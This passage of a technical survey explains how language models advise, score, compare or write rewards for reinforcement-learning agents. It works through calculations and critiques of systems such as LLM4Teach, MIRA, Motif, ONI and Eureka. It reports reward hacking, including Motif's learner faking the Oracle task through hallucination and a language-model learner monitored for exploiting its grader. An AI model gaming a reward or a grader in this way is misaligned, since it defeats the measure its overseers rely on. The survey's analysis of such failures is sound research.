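LLM4Teach, which Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses a language model as a teacher for a PPO learner. Tholl and colleagues give its loss as

loss = PPO loss + λ × H(teacher, learner)

where H measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over the states the learner visits. The weight λ falls during training. To obtain the teacher's probabilities, the software queried the language model once for every possible action. In the network defence task with 145 actions, that would mean 145 queries per state. Zhou and colleagues suggested reading the probabilities directly from the model's output layer, which takes a single pass.

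The extra loss term makes the recommended action more likely even if the learner has never tried it. A match bonus cannot do this, because the learner receives it only after choosing the action. The loss term is therefore especially useful early in training, when good actions are rare.

The drawback is that a loss term distorts the policy at any weight. Suppose the teacher always recommends the bridge and the learner picks it with probability p. The learner's expected return at the fork is 6.561 − 2.961 × p, and the loss term penalizes it by −λ × log p. Ideal training would then maximise

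6.561 − 2.961 × p + λ × log p

For λ below 2.961, the maximum is at p = λ / 2.961. With λ at 0.1, the learner crosses the bridge on 3.4% of visits and loses 0.1 per visit on average. The average loss always equals λ in this range. Unlike a one-off match bonus, which costs nothing until it exceeds the action gap, a loss term has no threshold. Its harm grows steadily with λ and disappears as λ falls to zero. (Real training won't match these numbers exactly, since PPO software often rescales the advantages.)

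Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested LLM4Teach on DoorKey, a grid world in which the learner must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. LLM4Teach succeeded in 97.0% of attempts under random seeds not used in training, compared with 2.3% for plain PPO.

### LaGO and advice learned from demonstrations

LaGO (Latent Action Guidance for Online Reinforcement Learning) also uses a loss term, but its adviser does not write text. Liu and colleagues start with Llama-2-7b and add small networks that convert the states and actions of a robot task into the model's internal format. A new output layer predicts the next action. They train these additions on expert demonstrations, then freeze the whole adviser and train a separate PPO learner with

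loss = PPO loss + β × prior loss

If the task has a fixed list of actions, the prior loss is −log π(a*|s), the same term that Tholl and colleagues use. For continuous actions, such as movements of a robot arm, the loss compares the adviser's whole distribution with the learner's.

In CLEVR-Robot, where the learner moves five balls into a requested arrangement, LaGO raised average success from 15.1% to 27.2%. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, success rose from 2.7% to 15.2%. The gains there were largest on tasks that the demonstrations covered, from 2.3% to 23.3%. On new tasks, success rose from 5.7% to 8.2% in the easier group and from 0.5% to 5.8% in the harder one.

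The comparison favours LaGO because plain PPO had no access to the demonstrations. A small policy trained directly on them might have improved as much, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. LaGO did clearly worse with the smaller TinyLlama, sometimes falling below plain PPO. This could reflect better knowledge in the larger model, or just a better ability to fit the demonstrations. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan and colleagues instead use an unmodified language model as the adviser, and report that it cut the number of samples needed to learn from stored data by over 90%.

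Running LaGO's adviser directly worked better than running the learner it trained, so LaGO's benefit is a much smaller controller, with about 57 thousand parameters instead of 7 billion. Liu and colleagues kept the guidance on throughout training, so the adviser's mistakes kept affecting the learner. They suggest reducing the guidance's weight as the learner improves.

### Advantage shaping from a memory of advice

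Nourzad and Joe-Wong's system, MIRA, stores advice in a memory and reuses it, so it needs few calls to a language model. Before training, the adviser, o4-mini, proposes subgoals and short sequences of actions. The learner's own attempts later replace stored sequences that turn out to be worse. At each step, the software compares the learner's behaviour with a stored sequence and computes a utility:

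U = c × r̂ × ρ × m

Here c is the confidence in the stored sequence, r̂ is its estimated progress towards a subgoal, and ρ is the similarity between that subgoal and the learner's current one. The match m is 1 if the position, direction and action all agree, 0.7 if only the direction differs, and lower otherwise. PPO then uses a shaped advantage in place of the ordinary advantage A:

Ã = η × A + ξ × U

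During training, the weight η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0. Early on, A is close to zero for most actions, so U mostly determines the direction of the updates.

The utility resembles a match bonus, but it stays out of the reward, so the learner's value estimates do not pass it back to earlier steps. This limits the harm from advice that the learner can follow repeatedly. A match bonus of 1 for every step of waiting at the fork would keep the learner there for ever. Suppose instead that ξ × U stays at 1 for waiting and η is 1. The learner waits more often as long as waiting costs less than 1 in true value. But waiting also lowers V, the value of being at the fork, which makes each further wait more costly. The two effects balance when

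6.561 − 0.9 × V = 1

This gives a V of about 6.18, only 0.38 below the 6.561 the learner could have had. The learner waits on about 38% of its steps at the fork.

The example also shows that the influence of the advice does not fade by itself. In a short companion paper, *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nourzad and Joe-Wong argue that the utility naturally becomes negligible as the advantage estimates become more reliable. But a reliable estimate can still be small. In the example, the advantages are exact, and the learner still waits 38% of the time. The longer MIRA paper requires ξ to fall to zero, and its proof assumes this. The influence therefore fades because the designer schedules it to, and it would fade even if the learner still needed the advice.

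The proof shows that MIRA's updates approach those of ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO can also get stuck, so the proof does not guarantee that a learner misled early in training will recover.

On DoorKey, MIRA succeeded in 95.3% of attempts with new seeds, and LLM4Teach in 97.0%. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from about −9 to +12 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. In a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, the two methods reached similar final returns, but MIRA made about 30 queries per run while LLM4Teach made more than 500.

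A few queries during training greatly increased MIRA's return on DoorKey. Its final return was 0.295 with only the initial advice, 0.902 with 10 further queries and 0.91 with 20, compared with 0.009 for plain PPO. Some replies to the later queries add action sequences to the memory, while others temporarily lower the probability of discouraged actions, so the result does not measure the effect of advantage shaping alone.

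### Value estimates seeded with advice

Advice can also change the action values that a learner estimates. Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, adds a term h(s, a) from a language model to the target of the Q-learning update:

target = r + gamma × max Q(s′, a′) + h(s, a)

Keeping h in every update would be the same as adding it to the reward, and a large h could change which policy is best. The main practical version avoids this by using the advice only once, before training. Later updates correct the values from experience, so wrong advice causes extra exploration but leaves no permanent term in the target.

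Q-shaping, a later version in Wu (2024), *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, works similarly. GPT-4o writes a program that produces a list of states, actions and suggested values. Helpful actions get positive values and unhelpful ones get zero or negative values. The learner first explores for 5,000 steps, and the software then trains its value network to reduce the average of

(suggested value − Q(s, a))²

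over the list. A second loss pushes the policy towards the helpful actions and away from the unhelpful ones. After that, the learner trains on the task's reward as usual.

Experience corrects some wrong values much faster than others. Suppose a Q-learner at the fork starts with estimates of 20 for the bridge and 7 for the path, and each try moves an estimate a tenth of the way to the true value. The learner keeps choosing the bridge. After 15 crossings, the estimate for the bridge has fallen below 7, so the learner tries the path.

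If the values start at 5 for the bridge and 0 for the path, the estimate for the bridge falls towards 3.6 and stays above 0, so the learner tries the path only when it explores at random. It needs eight tries to raise the path's estimate above 3.6, which takes about 160 visits if it explores the path on 5% of them. If the path's value starts at −20, the learner needs 21 tries, or about 420 visits. A low value for a good action is therefore the more dangerous mistake, because the learner rarely makes the tries that would correct it.

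Wu proves that the shaped values converge to the best values for the data the learner has collected. If the data contain no attempts at the path, the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will discover the path's value. Q-shaping also uses TD3, an off-policy algorithm that explores by adding small random changes to the chosen action, so it may never try a good action far from the current one.

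Across 20 tasks, Q-shaping improved sample efficiency by an average of 16.87% over the best standard algorithm for each task. Wu also reports an average gain of 253.80% over reward shaping with language models on four Meta-World tasks, ranging from 38.68% for closing a door to 406.04% for opening a drawer. The baseline for each of these four tasks was the better of Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward as a program.

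This was not a very strong test of those systems. Eureka is designed to improve its reward program over several rounds, but Wu allowed only one because each round takes a long time. The comparison also used peak return under the task's original reward, whereas the two baselines trained on rewards written by a language model. Wu acknowledges that such systems can raise success rates, which a comparison of returns may not show.

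Wu's selection of runs also favored Q-shaping. Wu started 20 learners, dropped the 10 weaker ones after the early exploration, and averaged the rest. A separate test shows that this selection was not the main source of the gain. Q-shaping reached the target performance on all four tasks without dropping any learners, while plain TD3 failed to reach it within a million steps on three of them. But that test switched on the value loss and the policy loss together, so it is unclear how much the value estimates contributed.

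### Decay over training

Many of these methods limit bad advice by reducing its weight over time. LLM4Teach lowers λ and MIRA lowers ξ. Q-shaping is an extreme case, since it applies the advice in one early phase and then stops. A simple schedule is

λₜ = λ₀ × (1 − t / T)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and the advice ends at step T. In the earlier calculation for the fork, the loss from bad advice equals λ, so halfway through this schedule the learner loses half as much per visit as at the start.

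Decaying λ does not require judging the adviser's quality, but good advice fades as quickly as bad advice. If λ reaches zero before the learner has found any reward, the learner has to explore a difficult task without help, which is the problem the advice was meant to solve.

### Weighting by uncertainty

The weight can instead depend on how certain the adviser is about a particular recommendation. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, combine the adviser's and the learner's action probabilities:

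P = (1 − H) × P_adviser + H × P_learner

Here H is the adviser's normalised entropy, so an undecided adviser has little influence. To estimate H, the software runs the adviser eight times with random parts of its network switched off and averages the results. The agent draws its actions from P, so a confident adviser largely controls the agent's behaviour, which makes the method partly enforcement.

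Bhatta and colleagues used BERT, a small language model, as the adviser and trained it on 21,500 examples from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. It chose the same action as A* 99.17% of the time. The task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives success rates over 1,000 training episodes.

| Method | 4 × 4 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without advice | 5.9% | 0.0% |
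| Gradual handover from adviser to learner | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| Advice without the repeated-run uncertainty estimate | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Weighting by uncertainty | 99.9% | 99.7% |

These figures come from a single random seed and measure the adviser and learner together, so they do not show whether the learner could do the task alone. The handover baseline may also not have worked as intended on the larger grid. Bhatta and colleagues say it starts with the adviser in full control. An adviser good enough to support 99.7% success should have produced many early successes, but the handover method had one success in 1,000 episodes.

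Uncertainty weighting also requires the language model's confidence to be a good guide to correctness. MIRA applies a similar check before it stores a new reply. If the model provides token probabilities, their average must be high enough. If it doesn't, MIRA queries the model three times and keeps an answer that appears at least twice. Either check can remove erratic answers, but mistakes the model makes consistently will pass.

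Suppose that at the fork the adviser gives the bridge a probability of 0.99. The normalised entropy of its advice is then about 0.08. Under Bhatta and colleagues' formula, the agent would cross the bridge on at least 91% of visits, even if the learner had learned to always take the path. The loss would average about 2.69 per visit for as long as the adviser remained confident. Multiplying the adviser's weight by a factor that falls to zero would eventually remove this loss.

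## Rewards from a language model's scores and preferences

A language model can also judge what the learner has already done. Software turns the judgement into a reward, and the learner still chooses its own actions. The judgement can be a score, a yes-or-no answer, a choice between two observations, or a measure of how closely an observation matches a written goal. As with a match bonus, the learner no longer needs the language model once it is trained.

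### Why judging an outcome is easier than naming an action

An adviser needs to know how often the bridge collapses to recommend the right action at the fork, but it can judge a finished trip just by recognising whether the learner got across. Suppose it gives +1 for a safe arrival and −1 for a collapse. The path is then worth 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656, and the bridge is worth 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.36. The learner settles on the path, even if the same language model would have recommended the bridge, because it learns from experience how often the bridge collapses, which the adviser didn't know.

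*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) is based on the principle that evaluating is often easier than generating. Its language model reads short descriptions of events and does not have to understand the learner's actions. This is useful because language models can be poor at predicting what actions do, as Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*.

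The advantage shrinks if the adviser has to judge an action before its outcome is clear. To score the first step onto the bridge, it must predict whether the bridge will hold, just as it would to recommend that step. Waiting for the outcome makes the judgement easier but delays the reward.

### A yes or no for an episode

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to use a language model to design rewards for such agents, according to Pternea and colleagues. It used GPT-3, which is long obsolete, but the basic design is simple and still useful.

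The prompt contains a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of the episode, and a question about whether the outcome meets the objective. Software converts the language model's answer to 1 or 0, and this number replaces the task's reward. The user can state the objective as a phrase or show it through examples. In a negotiation over books, hats and balls, for instance, three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation, showed what "stubborn" meant.

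Kwon and colleagues ran tests on the Ultimatum Game, matrix games and the negotiation. In the Ultimatum Game, the learner accepts or rejects a proposed split of money, and different users reject different splits. In the matrix games, two players each choose an action, and the user wants an outcome with a certain property, such as equal rewards.

| Task | Correct judgements | Accuracy of learners trained on them | Accuracy with the true reward |
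|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the learners were more accurate than the language model's judgements they learned from. Several outcomes can satisfy an objective, and a learner needs to find only one, so it doesn't matter much if the language model misses another.

Accuracy can also overstate how useful a reward is for training. For one negotiation style, a small classifier trained on the same examples was about as accurate as GPT-3, but only because it answered "no" 96% of the time and most of the behaviour was wrong. Learners trained on its answers did much worse than those trained on GPT-3's, since they hardly ever received a reward.

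This method needs at most one language-model call per episode. For the Ultimatum Game, the researchers asked GPT-3 to judge 50 proposals, saved the answers and used them as rewards. But in a long task where nearly every early attempt fails, one yes-or-no answer per episode helps no more than a sparse task reward.

### A score for every step

*Reward Guidance for Reinforcement Learning Tasks Based on Large Language Models* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes LMGT (Language Model Guided reward Tuning), which gives a language model the current state and the learner's action at every step. The model scores the action +1 for approval, 0 for neutrality or −1 for disapproval, and the software adds this score to the task's reward. The prompt can also include background knowledge, such as the rules of a game.

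In one test, the learner had to decide which watches were worth repairing before it knew the full costs. The table shows how much training each method needed before over 90% of decisions were profitable. RUDDER is an earlier method for tasks with delayed rewards, and temporal-difference learning is a family of methods that includes Q-learning.

| Method | Episodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| LMGT with temporal-difference learning | 417 | 114 |
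| RUDDER | 2,029 | 171 |
| Temporal-difference learning alone | 71,823 | 427 |

An episode took about 46 times as long with the language model as without it, but LMGT needed 172 times fewer episodes, so it still took less time overall.

This trade-off gets much worse in long tasks. Deng and colleagues report that, after 35 billion frames of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, LMGT scored 12,365.5 and a strong novelty-bonus method scored 9,049.4. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) used a smaller model on one GPU to label about 810,000 game messages in 19 to 20 hours, or roughly 12 per second. At that rate, scoring 35 billion frames would take nearly a century. Deng and colleagues report using a single GPU and do not explain how they scored so many steps, which makes their Atari results hard to interpret.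 They also acknowledge that they have not fully analysed how much computation the language model requires.

Errors enter each step's reward directly, and they depend on how well the model can read the state. With the state given as numbers, LMGT raised PPO's reward in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, by 11.85 after 1,000 steps. With the state given as an image, it lowered the reward by 8.50. In Blackjack, a model with 7 billion parameters made no difference, while one with 30 billion raised the average reward after 10,000 steps from 0.32 to 0.45. (Both figures are suspiciously high, since even perfect play loses slightly on average under ordinary casino rules. They may come from a small number of test hands.)

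Deng and colleagues justify the method on the grounds that shifting the reward is equivalent to starting Q-learning from different values. That is true of a constant added to every reward in an endless task, but not of scores that differ between actions. The scores are also large, spanning a range of 2. With a gamma of 0.99, the agent can lose at most 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200 points of return, compared with at most 1 point for *Ask the Expert*. An adviser that keeps approving a useless action could therefore make the agent do much worse at its task.

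### Testing the judgements without a learner

*Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) measured these errors directly. The language models were tested zero-shot, meaning with no worked examples or extra training. They read a text picture of a small game world before and after one action, then judged whether the action had achieved a subgoal, either picking up a key or unlocking a door. A learner would receive a bonus for each subgoal, but the study did not train a learner.

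A person labelled the same 256 transitions and found a subgoal achieved in 171 of them.

| Model and view | Source of the subgoals | Real successes recognised (of 171) | False successes (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, full screen | Researchers | 85 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, area around the player | Researchers | 132 | 37 |
| Llama-3-70B, full screen | The model itself | 165 | 66 |

The result in the last row arose partly because models often added subgoals, such as going to an object, that may be reasonable but were not on the human list.

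With the researchers' subgoals, 97% of Llama-3-70B's positive judgements were correct. But Pignatelli and colleagues had balanced the sample so that successes were common, and a beginner in a real game rarely achieves a subgoal. If one step in 100 achieved a subgoal and the error rates stayed the same, then in 10,000 steps the model would reward about 50 real successes and about 350 false ones, so only one reward in eight would be correct. The rate of false approval is imprecise because it is based on only three errors, but even a 1% rate would produce about two false rewards for each real one.

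### From comparisons to a reward function

The adviser can instead compare two observations and choose the one that shows more progress. A learner needs a number for each observation, so the software trains a small network, the *reward model*, to produce numbers r(o) that fit the choices. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / [exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂))]

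For example, suppose r is 2 for the message "You descend the stairs" and 0 for "It's solid stone" in a dungeon game. The formula then gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88 that the first message is preferred.

Training reduces −log P for the adviser's choice. This loss is 0.13 if the adviser chose the stairs and 2.13 if it chose the stone, so a surprising choice changes the numbers much more than an expected one. If the adviser has no preference, the loss is the average of these two losses, which is smallest when both messages have the same number.

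Suppose the network starts with 0 for both messages, so P is 0.5, and the adviser chooses the stairs. If the software could adjust the two numbers freely, a gradient step of size 1 would raise the number for the stairs to 0.5 and lower the one for the stone to −0.5, which would raise P to 0.73.

The less consistent the adviser's choices between two options, the smaller the difference between their numbers, so the software can build a graded scale from simple choices. If the adviser prefers A to B in 80% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If it also prefers B to C 80% of the time, the difference between A and C is 2.77. The formula then predicts that the adviser would prefer A to C 94% of the time, even if it never compared them.

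### Why comparisons can be steadier than scores

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of how language models are trained on human feedback, argues that preferences have several advantages over ratings. One likely advantage is that a comparison needs no fixed scale. Suppose an adviser would normally rate an open door 7 and a wall 5, but some of its calls produce ratings that are 3 points too high. If it rates the wall in one of those calls and the door in a normal one, the wall gets 8 and the door only 7. A comparison puts both in the same prompt, so a shift that affects them equally cancels out.

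The trained network further stabilizes the reward. It averages over many choices and, once fixed, always gives the same observation the same number, which a language model that scores each observation afresh may not do. Running the network at every step also takes far less compute than running the language model.

Neither advantage corrects a consistent bias. For example, Motif's language model tended to favour longer messages, and the reward model learned to do the same. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity and position among the known biases of language models used as judges. Presenting each pair in both orders and counting contradictory choices as ties would deal with the position bias but not the preference for length.

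Comparisons also leave the zero point undefined. Adding 5 to every r(o) changes none of the probabilities, but it can change what the learner does. At the fork, the path takes five steps, so adding a constant c to every reward makes the path worth 6.561 + 4.095 × c. Waiting forever is then worth 10 × c, which exceeds the value of the path when c is above about 1.11. A designer therefore has to choose a sensible zero before using the numbers as rewards.

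### Motif

Motif applied this method to NetHack, a game where the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. The game shows a text message on about 10% to 20% of screens. The researchers collected messages from agents that had trained for up to a billion steps. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, then compared 500,000 pairs of messages and chose the more promising one in each pair, or neither. It did this once, before the new agents started training.

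The software normalised the reward model's output and gave the learner

reward = r(message) / N³ if r(message) is at least the median, and 0 otherwise

where N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. The threshold removes the lower half of the scale, where the researchers expected much of the noise. The division limits repetition. If the count starts at 1, a second appearance earns one eighth of the first reward and a third earns one twenty-seventh. All repetitions together can never bring the total above about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this division, learners got stuck in endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their list of actions did not let them use.

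A learner trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Giving every message a reward of 1 was not competitive. This comparison, a kind of control that *Ask the Expert* lacks, shows that the language model's choices mattered, not just the fact that messages were rewarded.

The hardest task was to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. Adding Motif's reward to the task's own reward raised the success rate to about 30%, but the learner almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive until it met a certain monster, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Another monster could then look like the Oracle, and the game's software counted the task as complete.

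A learner trained only on the task's reward never found the flaw in that reward. Motif's reward trained the learner to survive long enough to exploit the flaw. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led to the intended solution instead, so a designer could hardly have predicted the result from the prompt. When the researchers counted only successes without hallucination, Motif still solved the task, though less often.

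Motif's performance fell only slightly when the number of labeled pairs was cut to about 100,000, but it collapsed with a few tens of thousands. Motif also needs a varied set of observations, which is harder to get than the labels. Zheng and colleagues point out that collecting these observations often requires an agent that can already make progress, which is what the method is supposed to produce.

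### Labels gathered during training

Zheng and colleagues' system, ONI, removes this requirement by labelling the learner's own experience. It runs 480 copies of NetHack at about 30,000 steps per second in total, while Llama-3.1-8B runs on a separate computer and labels the newest messages first. The learner never waits for these labels. Over 2 billion steps, the language model labels about 0.04% of what the learner observes.

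ONI can use the labels in three ways. The simplest is to store a "helpful" or "unhelpful" label for each message and give a reward of 1 whenever a message labeled helpful appears again. Messages without a label get no reward. The second is to train a classifier on the labels, which can also reward similar messages that the language model has not seen. But the classifier gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds. The third is to have the language model compare pairs of messages, as in Motif, which makes it possible to give a larger reward for finding more gold.

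ONI matched Motif's performance on a range of NetHack tasks without a dataset collected in advance. But its reward changes as labels arrive, so the learner has to keep adjusting its value estimates. Early mistakes may also affect which situations the learner reaches, and therefore which messages the language model labels next.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) extends comparisons to images. A vision-language model compares two short stretches of behaviour, each represented by its first, middle and last image. A first query produces descriptions and a comparison, and a second turns them into a final choice. A single image shows too little of what the agent did, while 30 images make each query much slower. Three images are a compromise, but they can still miss events, such as a robot dropping an object and picking it up again between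 two of the images.

### Similarity between a goal and an observation

A third kind of reward requires no written answer from the model. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text or image, with similar meanings ideally getting similar lists. The software computes one embedding u for the goal and another embedding v for each observation or its caption. The reward is their cosine similarity:

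similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. For example, if u is (3, 4) and v is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more.

Of the three methods, this one usually takes the least computation per observation. The software embeds the goal once for the whole run and passes each observation through the network once, without generating any text. It can therefore compute the reward much more often.

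*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents that break tasks into smaller skills, points out that the result depends heavily on the quality of the embeddings. Suppose the goal is an open door, and the similarity is 0.8 in front of the closed door and 0.9 once it opens and the episode ends. With a gamma of 0.9, standing in front of the closed door forever gives a total discounted reward of 8, while opening it gives 0.9, so the learner would leave it closed. A threshold of 0.85 would fix this example, but someone has to find the right threshold for each goal. Using the similarity as a potential, set to zero when the episode ends, would also remove the incentive to wait.

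Embedding similarity also gives little credit for necessary preparation, such as picking up a key, because a key may not resemble an open door. This may be one reason why embedding rewards performed worst in the 2024 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues. A language model that compares observations can identify such steps as useful, and Motif's reward did favour events such as finding hidden passages.

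Captions add another source of error. Deng and colleagues compared LMGT with ELLM, an embedding method, in a simulated house where a robot has to put objects away. LMGT did better when ELLM relied on captions from a trained network, but the two performed about equally well when ELLM received exact descriptions from the simulator. Much of ELLM's disadvantage therefore seems to have come from the captions rather than the embedding comparison.

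### When the learner is a language model

The same technique can train a language model on another model's judgements. As Yang and colleagues explain, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes at the end. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories using grades from a language model that stood in for a more expensive expert. The software averaged several grades for each story to reduce noise. After a fixed number of training steps, it collected a small sample of expert feedback to check whether the expert's score had started to fall, which would suggest that the learner was exploiting the grader. It kept these samples for reuse, and including expert feedback in the grader's prompt helped bring later grades closer to the expert's.

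## Rewards from code, plans and subgoals written by a language model

A language model can write a rule for rewards, such as a program or a list of subgoals, instead of judging a great many of the learner's observations itself. Ordinary software then applies the rule at every step with very little computation, and a person can read the rule before training starts. But a mistake in the rule affects every episode, and the model won't detect it because it no longer checks the learner's observations.

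### Eureka's search for a reward program

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, by now an old model, to write reward programs for simulated robots. Their system works in rounds:

1. The prompt contains a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. The model writes 16 reward programs independently of each other.
3. The software discards programs that crash and trains a learner with PPO on each of the rest. It then scores each trained learner on a fixed task metric, such as its success rate.
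4. The best program goes back into the prompt with a report on its training, and the model writes 16 new versions.

A search lasts five rounds, so it produces 80 programs. The researchers ran five searches per task, which means up to 400 training runs.

The report in step 4 lists how each part of the reward changed during training. A part that hardly changed may need a different scale, which a low score alone would not show. Removing these details lowered the average score on nine of the tasks by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also gave better results than one round of 32.

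One published example concerns a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first program added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so it paid the hand for moving away. The revised program replaced this with a term that pays for staying close. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) if the speed is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

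The penalty looks like another mistake because it shrinks as the object spins faster, from almost 0.2 just above the threshold to about 0.016 at a speed of 1. Anyone who read the code could have questioned both terms before training.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The PPO settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which favoured those rewards. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it picked its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same metric as the comparison, while each expert reward was a single design. Eureka's first-round programs were worse than the experts'. Wu's comparison with Q-shaping allowed Eureka only one round, so it did not test the better rewards Eureka produces in later rounds.

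The method does not guarantee that a program preserves the best policy, but the selection step gives some protection. If a program rewards the learner for standing next to a door, the learner will stand there and score zero on the task metric, and the software will drop the program. Detecting each such failure takes a full training run and requires a metric that measures what the designer wants. For a running humanoid, the researchers also replaced the automatic report with a person's written comments. Most of 20 volunteers preferred the resulting gait, which was slightly slower but more stable.

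### Text2Reward and CARD

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) have a language model write one reward program instead of searching through many. Their prompt describes the robot and the objects as a short set of Python classes and lists some useful functions. If the program crashes, the software sends the error message back to the model so it can fix the code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, learners trained on these rewards did about as well as, or better than, learners trained on rewards written by experts.

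When the result is wrong, a person watches a video of the trained learner and comments in plain language. For example, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down did not specify which way up, and one comment resolved the ambiguity. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% in the best case. The gains were smaller when the first program was poor. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, though they looked only at videos and learning curves.

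*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, which improves a reward program without human comments or a large search. The language model writes one program, a learner trains on its rewards, and the software records some of the learner's successes and failures. After the model revises the program, the software recalculates the rewards for those attempts. It trains a new learner only if the successes generally earn a higher average reward per step than the failures. Otherwise, it shows the model which attempts the program ranked in the wrong order.

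This test is easy to run, but a bad reward can pass it. Suppose a program gives 0.8 for each step spent next to a closed door and 1 for opening it, which ends the episode. A success in ten steps earns 8.2, or 0.82 per step. A failure that lasts 100 steps earns 80, or 0.80 per step. The program passes because the success has the higher average, but the learner maximises total reward and so would learn to stay next to the closed door. Sun and colleagues chose the average because long failures can accumulate more reward than short successes, but using it in the test doesn't remove that problem from training. In their door-unlocking example, the revision that worked included a large reward for completing the task, which is the right fix.

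The table gives Sun and colleagues' measurements of resource use. They count 96 queries for Eureka, not 80, because they treat its search as a first round followed by five revisions.

| Method | Queries to the model | Tokens used | Programs that failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward, without human comments | 1 | 1,724 | 48% |
| Eureka | 96 | 662,883 | 17% |
| CARD | 3 | 14,182 | 12% |

Xie and colleagues report a much lower failure rate for Text2Reward, about 10% before repair and almost zero afterwards. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and different sets of tasks.

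CARD's rewards matched or beat the expert ones on 10 of 12 tasks and clearly beat them on three. A third round of revision helped on two hard tasks but made the results considerably worse on two others, perhaps because the model kept changing a reward that already worked.

### Newer ways to search

Most newer systems keep Eureka's loop and change how the model looks for improvements. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a tree of reward programs, using one prompt to request a new form of reward and another to adjust only the weights. *MLREF* (2026) splits the reward into modules so the model can fix one without rewriting the others. *EvoNav* (2026) applies a three-stage search to robot navigation and gives the model several measures of performance instead of a single score. *R²E* (2026) assigns the model distinct roles, on the grounds that earlier systems, including Eureka, used it as a random generator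 of programs.

Even with these changes, most of the computation still goes into training learners to find out whether a reward works. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this training by having the language model rewrite a robot's control code after each attempt, without reinforcement learning. This is faster, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

### Suggested goals

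A list of goals is simpler to write than a reward program. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, the embedding method that Deng and colleagues compared with LMGT. A language model reads a description of the learner's situation and suggests goals, such as chopping down a nearby tree. The learner gets a reward when a caption of what it just did is similar enough to one of the goals, at most once per goal in each episode.

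Unlike the other methods in this section, ELLM may call the language model at every step. In a simulated house, Du and colleagues reduced the number of calls by asking the model whether each object belonged in each place and storing the answers.

In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, ELLM's learner unlocked about six achievements per episode without any reward from the game. Learners that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three, and a learner rewarded for the true goals unlocked nine. About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Nonsensical goals made up 16% of the suggestions but 32% of the rewards.

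A missing suggestion can do more lasting harm than a silly one. The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the learner had no incentive to learn to make one.

Du and colleagues then wanted the learner to perform particular tasks in the game, but training it further on those tasks worked poorly. It worked better to start a new learner and let the old one choose half of the new learner's exploratory actions. The language model's advice, first used as a reward, now partly overrode the new learner's choices.

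### A plan for a key and a door

ELLM's goals are unordered, but many tasks require actions in a particular order. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) has a language model solve a simplified version of the task. In a game with a locked door, the simplified actions are picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal, and the learner still has to work out every turn and step.

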